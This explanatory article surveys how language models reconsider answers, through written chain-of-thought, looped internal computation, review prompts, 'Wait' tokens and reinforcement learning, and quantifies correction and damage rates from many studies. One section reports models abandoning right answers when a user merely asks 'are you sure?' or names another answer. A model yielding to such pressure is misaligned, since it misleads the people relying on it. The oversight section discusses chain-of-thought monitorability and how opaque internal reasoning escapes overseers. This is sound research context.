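# Built-in iterative computation and written chain-of-thought as ways for a language model to reconsider its answer

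## What counts as reconsidering, and how is it measured?

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. It can spend extra computation on a question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought or written reasoning. It can also repeat computation inside the network, with no text between the repetitions. Either method may replace the answer the model would have given at once with a better or worse one. The internal repetitions leave no text for people who want to check the reasoning, which is why reports in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses them started a public dispute.

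### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens (the attention step) and then transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector between two layers is called its hidden state. After the last layer, an output head converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. Each run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The software then adds the new token to the text and starts another pass.

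An ordinary transformer uses the same number of layers for hard and easy questions. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but a result from a late layer cannot return to an early layer during the same pass. That matters for problems where each step depends on the previous one, such as tracking a ball under cups through many swaps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input grows. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve.

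Such proofs concern inputs of growing length and do not establish the limits of a particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives figures for real models. It treats the network as a circuit of simple operations and measures its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that does not pass through readable text. For a transformer with L layers, T tokens of text and hidden states of D numbers, this depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so it depends mainly on the number of layers. The paper's upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 is 4,490 operations for the one-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

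The limit also appears in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in which a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to answer without intermediate steps.

### Two ways to add steps

Written reasoning gets around the network's fixed depth by feeding its output back in as text. Each new token enters at the first layer, so that layer can use something computed in the last layer on the previous pass. A prompt can elicit this behaviour, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers can make it long and habitual. Tokens carry much less information than the network's internal states. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, against about 40,960 for a hidden state of 2,560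 numbers. These figures measure raw capacity, which a model does not necessarily use in full. However, the text remains available to both later passes and human readers.

Built-in iteration keeps the intermediate results as vectors. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped model, the same block of layers runs several times for each token. In continuous thought, the model takes its last hidden state as the next input, in place of a written token. Learned search is a looser category, in which a network learns through training to generate, compare and drop candidate plans in its activations. Most of the evidence for it comes from puzzles and games. All of these can lengthen the computation between readable tokens. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) expect this depth to grow slowly in standard transformers as developers scale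 them up, while designs that pass hidden states forward could raise it substantially.

### Three forms of first answer

Reconsideration here means further computation that could replace a model's first answer, whether or not it does. The first answer is the one the model has before that computation. Researchers have three ways to identify the first answer.

The simplest way to measure reconsidering is to start from the first candidate answer in the written reasoning. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a second language model go through reasoning traces line by line and mark every candidate answer. Human checkers accepted 94% of 426 such extractions. The method works on any readable trace, but it starts measuring late, since a good deal of reasoning may come before the first written candidate.

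Researchers can also make a model answer before it finishes reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut the reasoning after each sentence, added the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and recorded what the model produced. This gave a series of answers, starting with one produced before any reasoning. However, a model will answer when prompted even if its reasoning has not reached an answer. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, used two differently worded prompts to request answers from the same unfinished traces. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time by the final third. Two annotators also labelled 134 cases in which repeated prompts had produced the same wrong answer. They judged that the model had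 settled on that answer in only about a quarter of the cases, that it had not converged on any answer in more than half, and that the rest were artefacts of the answer format.

The remaining method reads a prediction out of the hidden states while the model works, using either the logit lens, which applies the output head to a hidden state from an earlier layer, or a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the answer from hidden states. Both can mislead. A probe can pick up information that the model itself would not have used at that point, and a probe that fails may be the wrong kind for the task. In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), simple probes on single tokens performed near chance, while probes that pooled the whole trace so far performed well. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to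 track only the probability of the correct answer, so it can show when a right answer appears but not which wrong answer it replaced.

Reconsideration seems easiest to measure in looped models, because every loop ends at the point where the output head normally reads. An answer can therefore be decoded after each loop without approximation, as Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. They define the decision iteration as the first loop after which the most likely token no longer changes. But an answer may change between loops because the early loops are poor at producing answers, rather than because the model reconsidered. Ouro, a small looped model, solved 6.5% of 200 GSM8K problems after one loop and 20.0% after two in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which warns that part of this jump may reflect a weak first exit.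 The looped decision model in *SanSi* (2026) changed 29.2% of its answers between the first and second loops, while a variant whose training scored only the last loop changed 58.4%, because its early loops had not been trained to answer.

The methods can disagree because the text shows only what the model has put into words, a forced answer depends partly on the demand to answer, and a decoded answer depends on the decoder. Boppana and colleagues applied a text reader, forced answers and probes to the same traces from two large models. On general-knowledge questions, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved at broadly similar rates. In some smaller models, the probes improved along the trace but the forced answers did not. Across the nine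 models that Li and colleagues tested, the decoded and written answers agreed in timing on 61.9% of steps.

### Correction, damage and net gain

Once a first answer is fixed, the accounting is simple. Let p be the share of first answers that are right. The correction rate c is the share of wrong first answers that end up right, and the damage rate d is the share of right first answers that end up wrong. Then:

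final accuracy = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

gain = (1 − p)c − pd

Suppose a model first answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, so its initial accuracy p is 0.80. Further computation corrects 30 of the 200 wrong answers (a correction rate c of 0.15) and spoils 16 of the 800 right ones (a damage rate d of 0.02). Accuracy rises only 1.4 points, from 80.0% to 81.4%, even though c is more than seven times d. In general, accuracy improves only if c exceeds d × p/(1 − p). The multiplier p/(1 − p) rises from 4 at p = 0.80 to 19 at p = 0.95 because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil.

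Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier version of this sum in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Zhang (2026) applied it to 29 models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, giving each model its own answer back with an instruction to review it. The rows below are calculated from Zhang's counts on GSM8K and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions.

| Model and benchmark | First accuracy (p) | Damage rate (d) | Correction rate (c) | c needed to break even | Gain in points |
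|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 4.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 16.3% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 8.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 45.6% | −1.1 |

Both Llama models corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but still had a much larger net gain because it had so few right answers to begin with. The benchmarks differ, so these results don't rank the two models, but they show that a net gain reveals little about how often a model corrects wrong answers or abandons right ones.

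*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) instead reports both kinds of change as shares of all questions, which would turn the 15% and 2% in the worked example into 3.0% and 1.6%. Comparing correction rates between models can also mislead. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found rates 1.6 to 1.7 times higher in weaker models than in a stronger one, and suggests this is because the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and harder to fix.

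The gain from repeating the process changes from round to round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two rates for a single question, c and d, stay constant, the chance of a right answer tends towards c/(c + d). With the rates in the worked example, that limit is about 88%, and a model that started above it would lose accuracy. Over a whole benchmark, the rates would probably drift because the easy errors are corrected first.

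### Changed answers and better ones

A model can change its answer without improving it. It may replace one wrong answer with another, which neither rate records, or it may waver between answers. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues found about three brief flips per trace, in which the forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. They therefore also apply a filter that accepts a new answer only after it has held for several sentences in a row. A change of approach in the text is even weaker evidence of improvement than a change of answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million traces and found a visible shift of strategy in about 6% of them, and these shifts seldom raised accuracy.

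Correcting an answer is harder to distinguish from reasoning well enough to get it right the first time. Kang and colleagues trained two models on reasoning traces cut off at different points, from just after the first candidate answer to just after the sixth, keeping the total amount of training text equal. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first candidates and only 0.3 from later revision, so training on longer traces mostly raised p, as defined above.

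A study that forces a model to answer early can mistake unfinished work for reconsideration. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped small models partway through arithmetic problems that they went on to solve. After the first step, the models had the right answer in fewer than 5% of cases. If a study counts the forced guess at that point as a wrong first answer, nearly every solved problem becomes a "correction", even though the model was still working the answer out. Correction rates that start from forced early answers therefore tend to be too high, and are not comparable with rates that start from a finished written answer.

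### Terms for oversight

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from what the overseer can observe. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the reasoning as text. Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Under the scoring in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a trace can get full marks for legibility even if it is confused or says nothing useful about the final output. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on legibility but define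 it differently, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

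## Does telling a model to think again improve its answer?

The easiest way to get more written reasoning from a language model is to ask for it. If a user adds "Let's think step by step" to a question, the model writes out intermediate steps that it would otherwise tend to skip. This instruction takes effect before the model answers, so it can raise the accuracy of first answers without any reconsidering. Review prompts and forced continuation act later. A review prompt shows the model its own answer and asks for a check. Forced continuation prevents the model from ending its reasoning, adds a word such as "Wait", and lets the model continue. Neither method requires training the model to revise.

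### Review prompts in 2023

Early studies reported that review prompts raised accuracy by about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 points on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiments with and without access to the correct answers. The model answered, wrote feedback on its answer, and answered again with the feedback in its context, for up to two rounds.

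| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column follows the earlier studies, in which the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped once the model was right. This rule sets the damage rate to zero, so accuracy cannot fall, but it has little practical use because it requires knowing the answers already. With the key, GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its wrong answers on CommonSenseQA. Without the key, its accuracy fell by 34 points because it also replaced a large share of its right answers.

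Huang and colleagues found two more faults in the earlier work. In one constrained-writing task, the review prompt contained fuller instructions than the first prompt, and review appeared to raise the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When they moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and review lowered the score to 75.1. Some studies had also compared methods that use many model responses against a single answer. When both methods used nine responses on GSM8K, a debate between copies of one model scored 83.0% and a majority vote over independent answers scored 88.2%.

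GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions per benchmark, so its drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets and lost only about one point on GSM8K. The large losses came from GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant, and from Llama-2, which fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. The "cannot" in the title is therefore stronger than the data for the better models justify, though none of them improved.

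### Re-tests on newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested review prompts on five newer models and found gains in most cases. They chose tasks where a second look might help. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must find true/false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Their counts give the following rates for three of the models, using the multiple-choice parts of BBEH and HLE.

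| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Damage rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 1% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | BBEH | 39.0% | 42.8% | 8% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | HLE | 13.5% | 20.0% | 63% | 17% |
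| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH | 84.0% | 85.1% | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 27% | 16% |

On SAT, the models fixed most of their errors and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy on HLE also rose slightly, but the pattern of changes was quite different. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of the 200 questions correctly. After review, it got 17 of those wrong and 22 others right. This looks more like guessing again than correcting errors, and accuracy rose only because so few of the first answers were right.

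The ease of checking an answer seems to matter on tasks other than SAT too. Two language models rated how easily a solver could verify an answer to each BBEH task, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from review. Review raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell.

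The SAT gains probably overstate the benefit of review itself. The review prompt tells the model to check the clauses one by one, but the first prompt does not. This is a milder form of the fault that Huang and colleagues found. Stav and colleagues also had no comparison in which the model used the same amount of computation on independent attempts. Still, review did almost no damage on SAT, which is hard to explain by extra computation alone and contradicts the idea that models can never judge their own answers.

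### Forcing the model to continue

A reasoning model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced this marker with "Wait" in the output of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on 1,000 reasoning traces. When they did this repeatedly, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

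The choice of word made some difference. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker twice without adding anything lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA-Diamond. With "Wait" added both times, accuracy stayed at 93.0% on MATH-500 and rose to 59.6% on GPQA-Diamond. "Hmm" gave the same scores on these two benchmarks. Gains leveled off at about six continuations, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

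Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found that accuracy can also fall. They tested three smaller models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. They explain the curve with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. Let v be the spread of the model's answers, s the width of the region that scores well, and m the distance between the two centres. Then:

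expected score = exp(−m² / 2(s² + v²)) / √(2π(s² + v²))

If the model's answers centre far from the right one, a wider spread at first covers more of the good region. The score peaks when s² + v² = m², then declines as the answers scatter further. If the centres are already close, extra spread only lowers the score. Consistent with this, the smallest model's sampled answers became more varied as more "Wait"s were added. But this is only a correlation, and answers to mathematics problems do not lie on a line in any obvious sense.

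If the correction and damage rates from the previous section stayed constant, and were not so high that answers mostly switched back and forth between right and wrong, accuracy would move steadily towards its limit. A rise followed by a fall means that the rates changed, perhaps because the model fixed the easy errors early and kept spoiling right answers.

Adding "Wait" can help newer models less. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested it on Qwen3.5-4B after training the model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response. With a 64,000-token limit at test time, "Wait" added roughly 2,600 tokens on each of three benchmarks, but accuracy stopped rising once the limit reached 16,000 tokens on two of them and 32,000 on the third.

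These studies mostly report net accuracy. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro count both the answers fixed and the answers spoiled for a related method, in which they ran a small Qwen model a second time with an added cue to reconsider and think step by step. Over 320,000 pairs of attempts at MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt fixed 50,574 of the wrong answers (23.3%) and spoiled 23,500 of the right ones (22.8%). Because these rates are so close, accuracy rose only because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones. At a starting accuracy of 80%, the same rates would have lowered accuracy by about 14 points. On cryptic crosswords, the second attempt fixed 5,380 answers and spoiled 5,004.

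### Errors in the model's own text

A model may leave an error in place because it doesn't know better, or because nothing prompts it to look again. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer appears as the model's own output, and the model continues from there. The "blind spot" is the proportion of the first score that is lost in the second:

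blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The errors ranged from trivial slips to real mistakes in mathematical solutions. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% and raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In typical instruction-following datasets, the median example contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two datasets of reasoning traces the medians are 30 and 170.

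Tsui also found a direction in the hidden states of two models that distinguishes the user's text from the model's own. Shifting the hidden states towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" barely moved the hidden states in this direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

The 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models miss errors in ordinary use, because Tsui inserted the errors. When he took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The two versions also differ in more than whose error it is, since an error in the user's message gives the model a new turn in which to respond. Every item contains an error, so the benchmark measures how often "Wait" leads models to correct wrong answers, but not how often it leads them to abandon right ones.

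### Taking the word away

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether "Wait" is essential to good reasoning. Their method, NoWait, made it almost impossible for the model to choose "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check" and similar words at each step. The table shows accuracy with and without NoWait on three mathematics competitions, along with the change in tokens.

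| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

Most of the accuracy changes are small enough to be noise. The scoring also favours shorter reasoning, because a response that reached 32,768 tokens before finishing counted as wrong. The method reduced accuracy more in other tests. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, used 60% fewer tokens on one benchmark but lost 7.25 points. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025.

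Blocking the words did not stop models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false root and tested its solution against both original equations, but it no longer worked through the same algebra five times. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the rechecks in reasoning traces and found that about 85–95% only confirmed earlier work, which helps explain why so much of the text was unnecessary.

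The two results are compatible because the models and conditions differed. Tsui's models rarely checked their own output and always had an error to correct, so a prompt to look again helped a great deal. The larger models in the NoWait study already checked often and were usually right, so most extra checks had nothing to fix. The results suggest that "Wait" can trigger a check but is not needed for one, and that how much it helps depends on how many errors remain and whether the model would have looked for them anyway. The smaller Qwen3 models may be an exception, since their checking seems to depend more on words like "Wait".

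### A request to reconsider is also a hint

People tend to ask "are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, so a model that changes its answer may have found an error, or it may have taken the question as evidence that there was one. An experiment that challenges only wrong answers cannot distinguish these explanations. The early review studies had this problem because they used an answer key to give the model another attempt only when it was wrong.

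The hint can be strong. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, cite an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Their own work shows how much the wording matters. Naming a particular answer in the challenge raised the share of responses that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Even the position of a formatting instruction had an effect. Moving it from the challenge to the original question made one small model abandon right answers 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often, on the same questions. (Giving way to a user's opinion is a wider problem, and a later section returns to it.)

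It is hard to write a neutral prompt, one that doesn't suggest whether the model's answer is right or wrong. One of Huang and colleagues' prompts told the model to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", then asked it to report any serious problems. After one round, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5%. With a plainer request to verify the answer and explain, it fell only to 58.0%. Stav and colleagues told the model that wrote the critique not to assume the answer was right or wrong. Their next prompt, however, asked for "a new, correct solution" and told the model not to mention that it was correcting a mistake.

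A more informative test challenges right and wrong answers in the same words and compares how often the model changes each. A model that can detect errors will change wrong answers more often than right ones, while one that merely follows the hint will change both equally often. Gupta and colleagues add a control sentence of similar length that gives no instruction, and they sample each response 20 times because a single most-likely response can hide a tendency to switch. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, starts from the same point in a trace and varies whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning and whether it gets an independent search for candidate answers. This can help show whether a model is stuck because of what it has already written or because it has no alternative to consider.

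Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, applied a neutral challenge to an agent built on GPT-5.5 after it judged whether a customer-service task was possible. Some tasks had missing records or conflicting requirements. They scored the agent's response as the correction rate (the share of wrong judgements it reversed) minus the damage rate (the share of right judgements it reversed). An agent that changed its judgement merely because it was challenged would score about zero. Whether accuracy rises also depends on how often the agent was right at first. The researchers had already tuned the agent's prompts and control software on the same tasks, so the score may overstate its ability. The agent could also check its judgement against records, which a model answering a general-knowledge question from memory cannot do.

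## Does reinforcement learning teach models to overturn their answers in writing?

Review prompts are used on a model after training. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it could teach the model to revise its answers without being prompted. For reasoning models, it usually relies on questions whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. The model writes several solutions to the same question, and the software compares each final answer with the known result. Training then makes the tokens in solutions with correct final answers more likely and those in solutions with wrong final answers less likely.

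### What the reward reinforces

One common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each solution against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The reward r is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. As Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Know When to Stop*, GRPO applies a solution's score to every token in it. Training therefore reinforces both the mistaken steps and the reconsideration when a solution reaches a wrong answer and then corrects it. If a solution finds the right answer and then abandons it, training penalises the steps that led to the right answer as well as those that abandoned it.

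Rewarding correct final answers could teach a model to revise, but solutions that are right from the start get the same score and are usually more common. Suppose a model's first answer is right 60% of the time, and it corrects 10% of its wrong answers without changing any right ones to wrong. Out of 100 solutions, 64 end right, and only 4 of those contain a correction, so most of the reinforcement goes to whatever made the first answer right.

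### Training aimed at revision

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to reward revision directly with a method they call SCoRe. Their models wrote a full solution, were told that it might contain an error, and wrote a second one. They report changed answers as shares of all problems, which the table converts into damage and correction rates for MATH problems and for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

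| Training and benchmark | First answer | Second answer | Damage rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, MATH | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| Imitating corrections, MATH | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| SCoRe, MATH | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |
| None, HumanEval | 53.7% | 56.7% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Imitating corrections, HumanEval | 56.1% | 54.3% | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| SCoRe, HumanEval | 52.4% | 64.6% | 5.7% | 31.9% |

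Training the model to imitate corrections, using pairs of wrong and right solutions, failed partly because the model got better at correcting the wrong solutions in its training data but worse at correcting its own, which contained different errors. It also learned to make few changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the first and second attempts avoided the mismatch, since the model practised on its own errors, but the model still stopped changing its answers. Both attempts became more accurate while the gap between them stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can earn equal reward on the training problems by learning to improve a first answer or by giving the best possible first answer and repeating it.

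SCoRe makes the second strategy less attractive. In its first stage, training rewards only the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

The bonus is positive when a wrong answer becomes right, negative when a right answer becomes wrong, and zero otherwise. On MATH, the second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points with both the first stage and the bonus, by 2.2 without the first stage, and by 2.6 without the bonus. A model trained only to answer once had the highest first-attempt accuracy, 61.8%, but lost 2.4 points when it tried to revise its answers.

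On MATH, SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The net effect of revising went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On HumanEval, by contrast, 7.3 of the 9.2 points gained came from correcting more wrong answers. So training can raise the correction rate, but in these experiments doing so required a reward designed for the purpose. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, on Gemini models that are now old.

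### After the first candidate answer

If current reasoning models revise their answers, they do so within a single trace. Kang and colleagues applied their method of marking candidate answers, described earlier, to eight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four were trained with reinforcement learning and four on the outputs of stronger models. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Here, the "first answer" is the first candidate in the written reasoning, and a "reflection" is the text between one candidate and the next.

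Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous candidate answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The most direct evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first candidate answers rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. The contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

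Learning from written examples gave similar results. In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, which used traces from Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the gain from longer traces came from better first candidates. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, later reflection contributed more, 1.15 of 3.8 points. The researchers also varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction, from none to all. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one showed no clear trend, staying between 5.0% and 5.9% in one model and between 3.6% and 4.6% in the other.

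However, the 2% figure is a share of all pairs of successive candidates, not only those that start with a wrong answer. A trace that finds the right answer and then checks it six times adds six confirmations and no opportunity for a correction. Models also checked more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidates per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025.

The accuracies of first and final answers give a better estimate:

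net share fixed = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100% − first accuracy)

The formula subtracts the right answers that the model changed to wrong ones, so the true correction rate is at least as high as the formula's result. The table applies it to Kang and colleagues' results. The overall columns average the five benchmarks, and the AIME column combines the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

| Model | First candidate, overall | Final answer, overall | Net share fixed, overall | Net share fixed, MATH-500 | Net share fixed, AIME |
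|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 6% |
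| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 3% |

On average, the models fixed about one in eight of their wrong first candidates, far more than 2% but still a small minority. They did much better on MATH-500 than on AIME, but the MATH-500 figures may be too high. Human checkers rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, and only 5% to 16% of first candidates on MATH-500 were wrong. Some apparent corrections may therefore begin with an intermediate result that the extractor mistook for an answer.

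After reinforcement learning, the models had fewer wrong first candidates to fix, yet later reflection added marginally more points than before. They must therefore have fixed a somewhat larger share of their errors, though training still mainly improved the first candidate.

Later reflection also has some use. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer reduced its token use by 29.9% but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. Text that only confirms what came before seems easier to remove, as the NoWait results suggested. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, blocked "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability, which is typical of such passages. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% with little change in accuracy.

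### Rewarding each change of answer

GRPO gives each solution a single score, which may be part of the reason revision improves so little. DASH, a method from Lee and colleagues, instead divides each solution at its candidate answers. It rewards the text leading to a right candidate and penalises the text leading to a wrong one, even within the same solution. Each repeated confirmation of a right answer receives a smaller reward, and the penalty grows the longer a model continues towards a wrong one.

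Training a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.65% to 56.95%, but lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 46.1% to 45.4%. Adding DASH brought the average to 57.48% and AIME 2025 to 47.2%. Adding DASH to a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias towards long answers raised the average from 58.13% to 59.45%, but lowered AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 47.5%.

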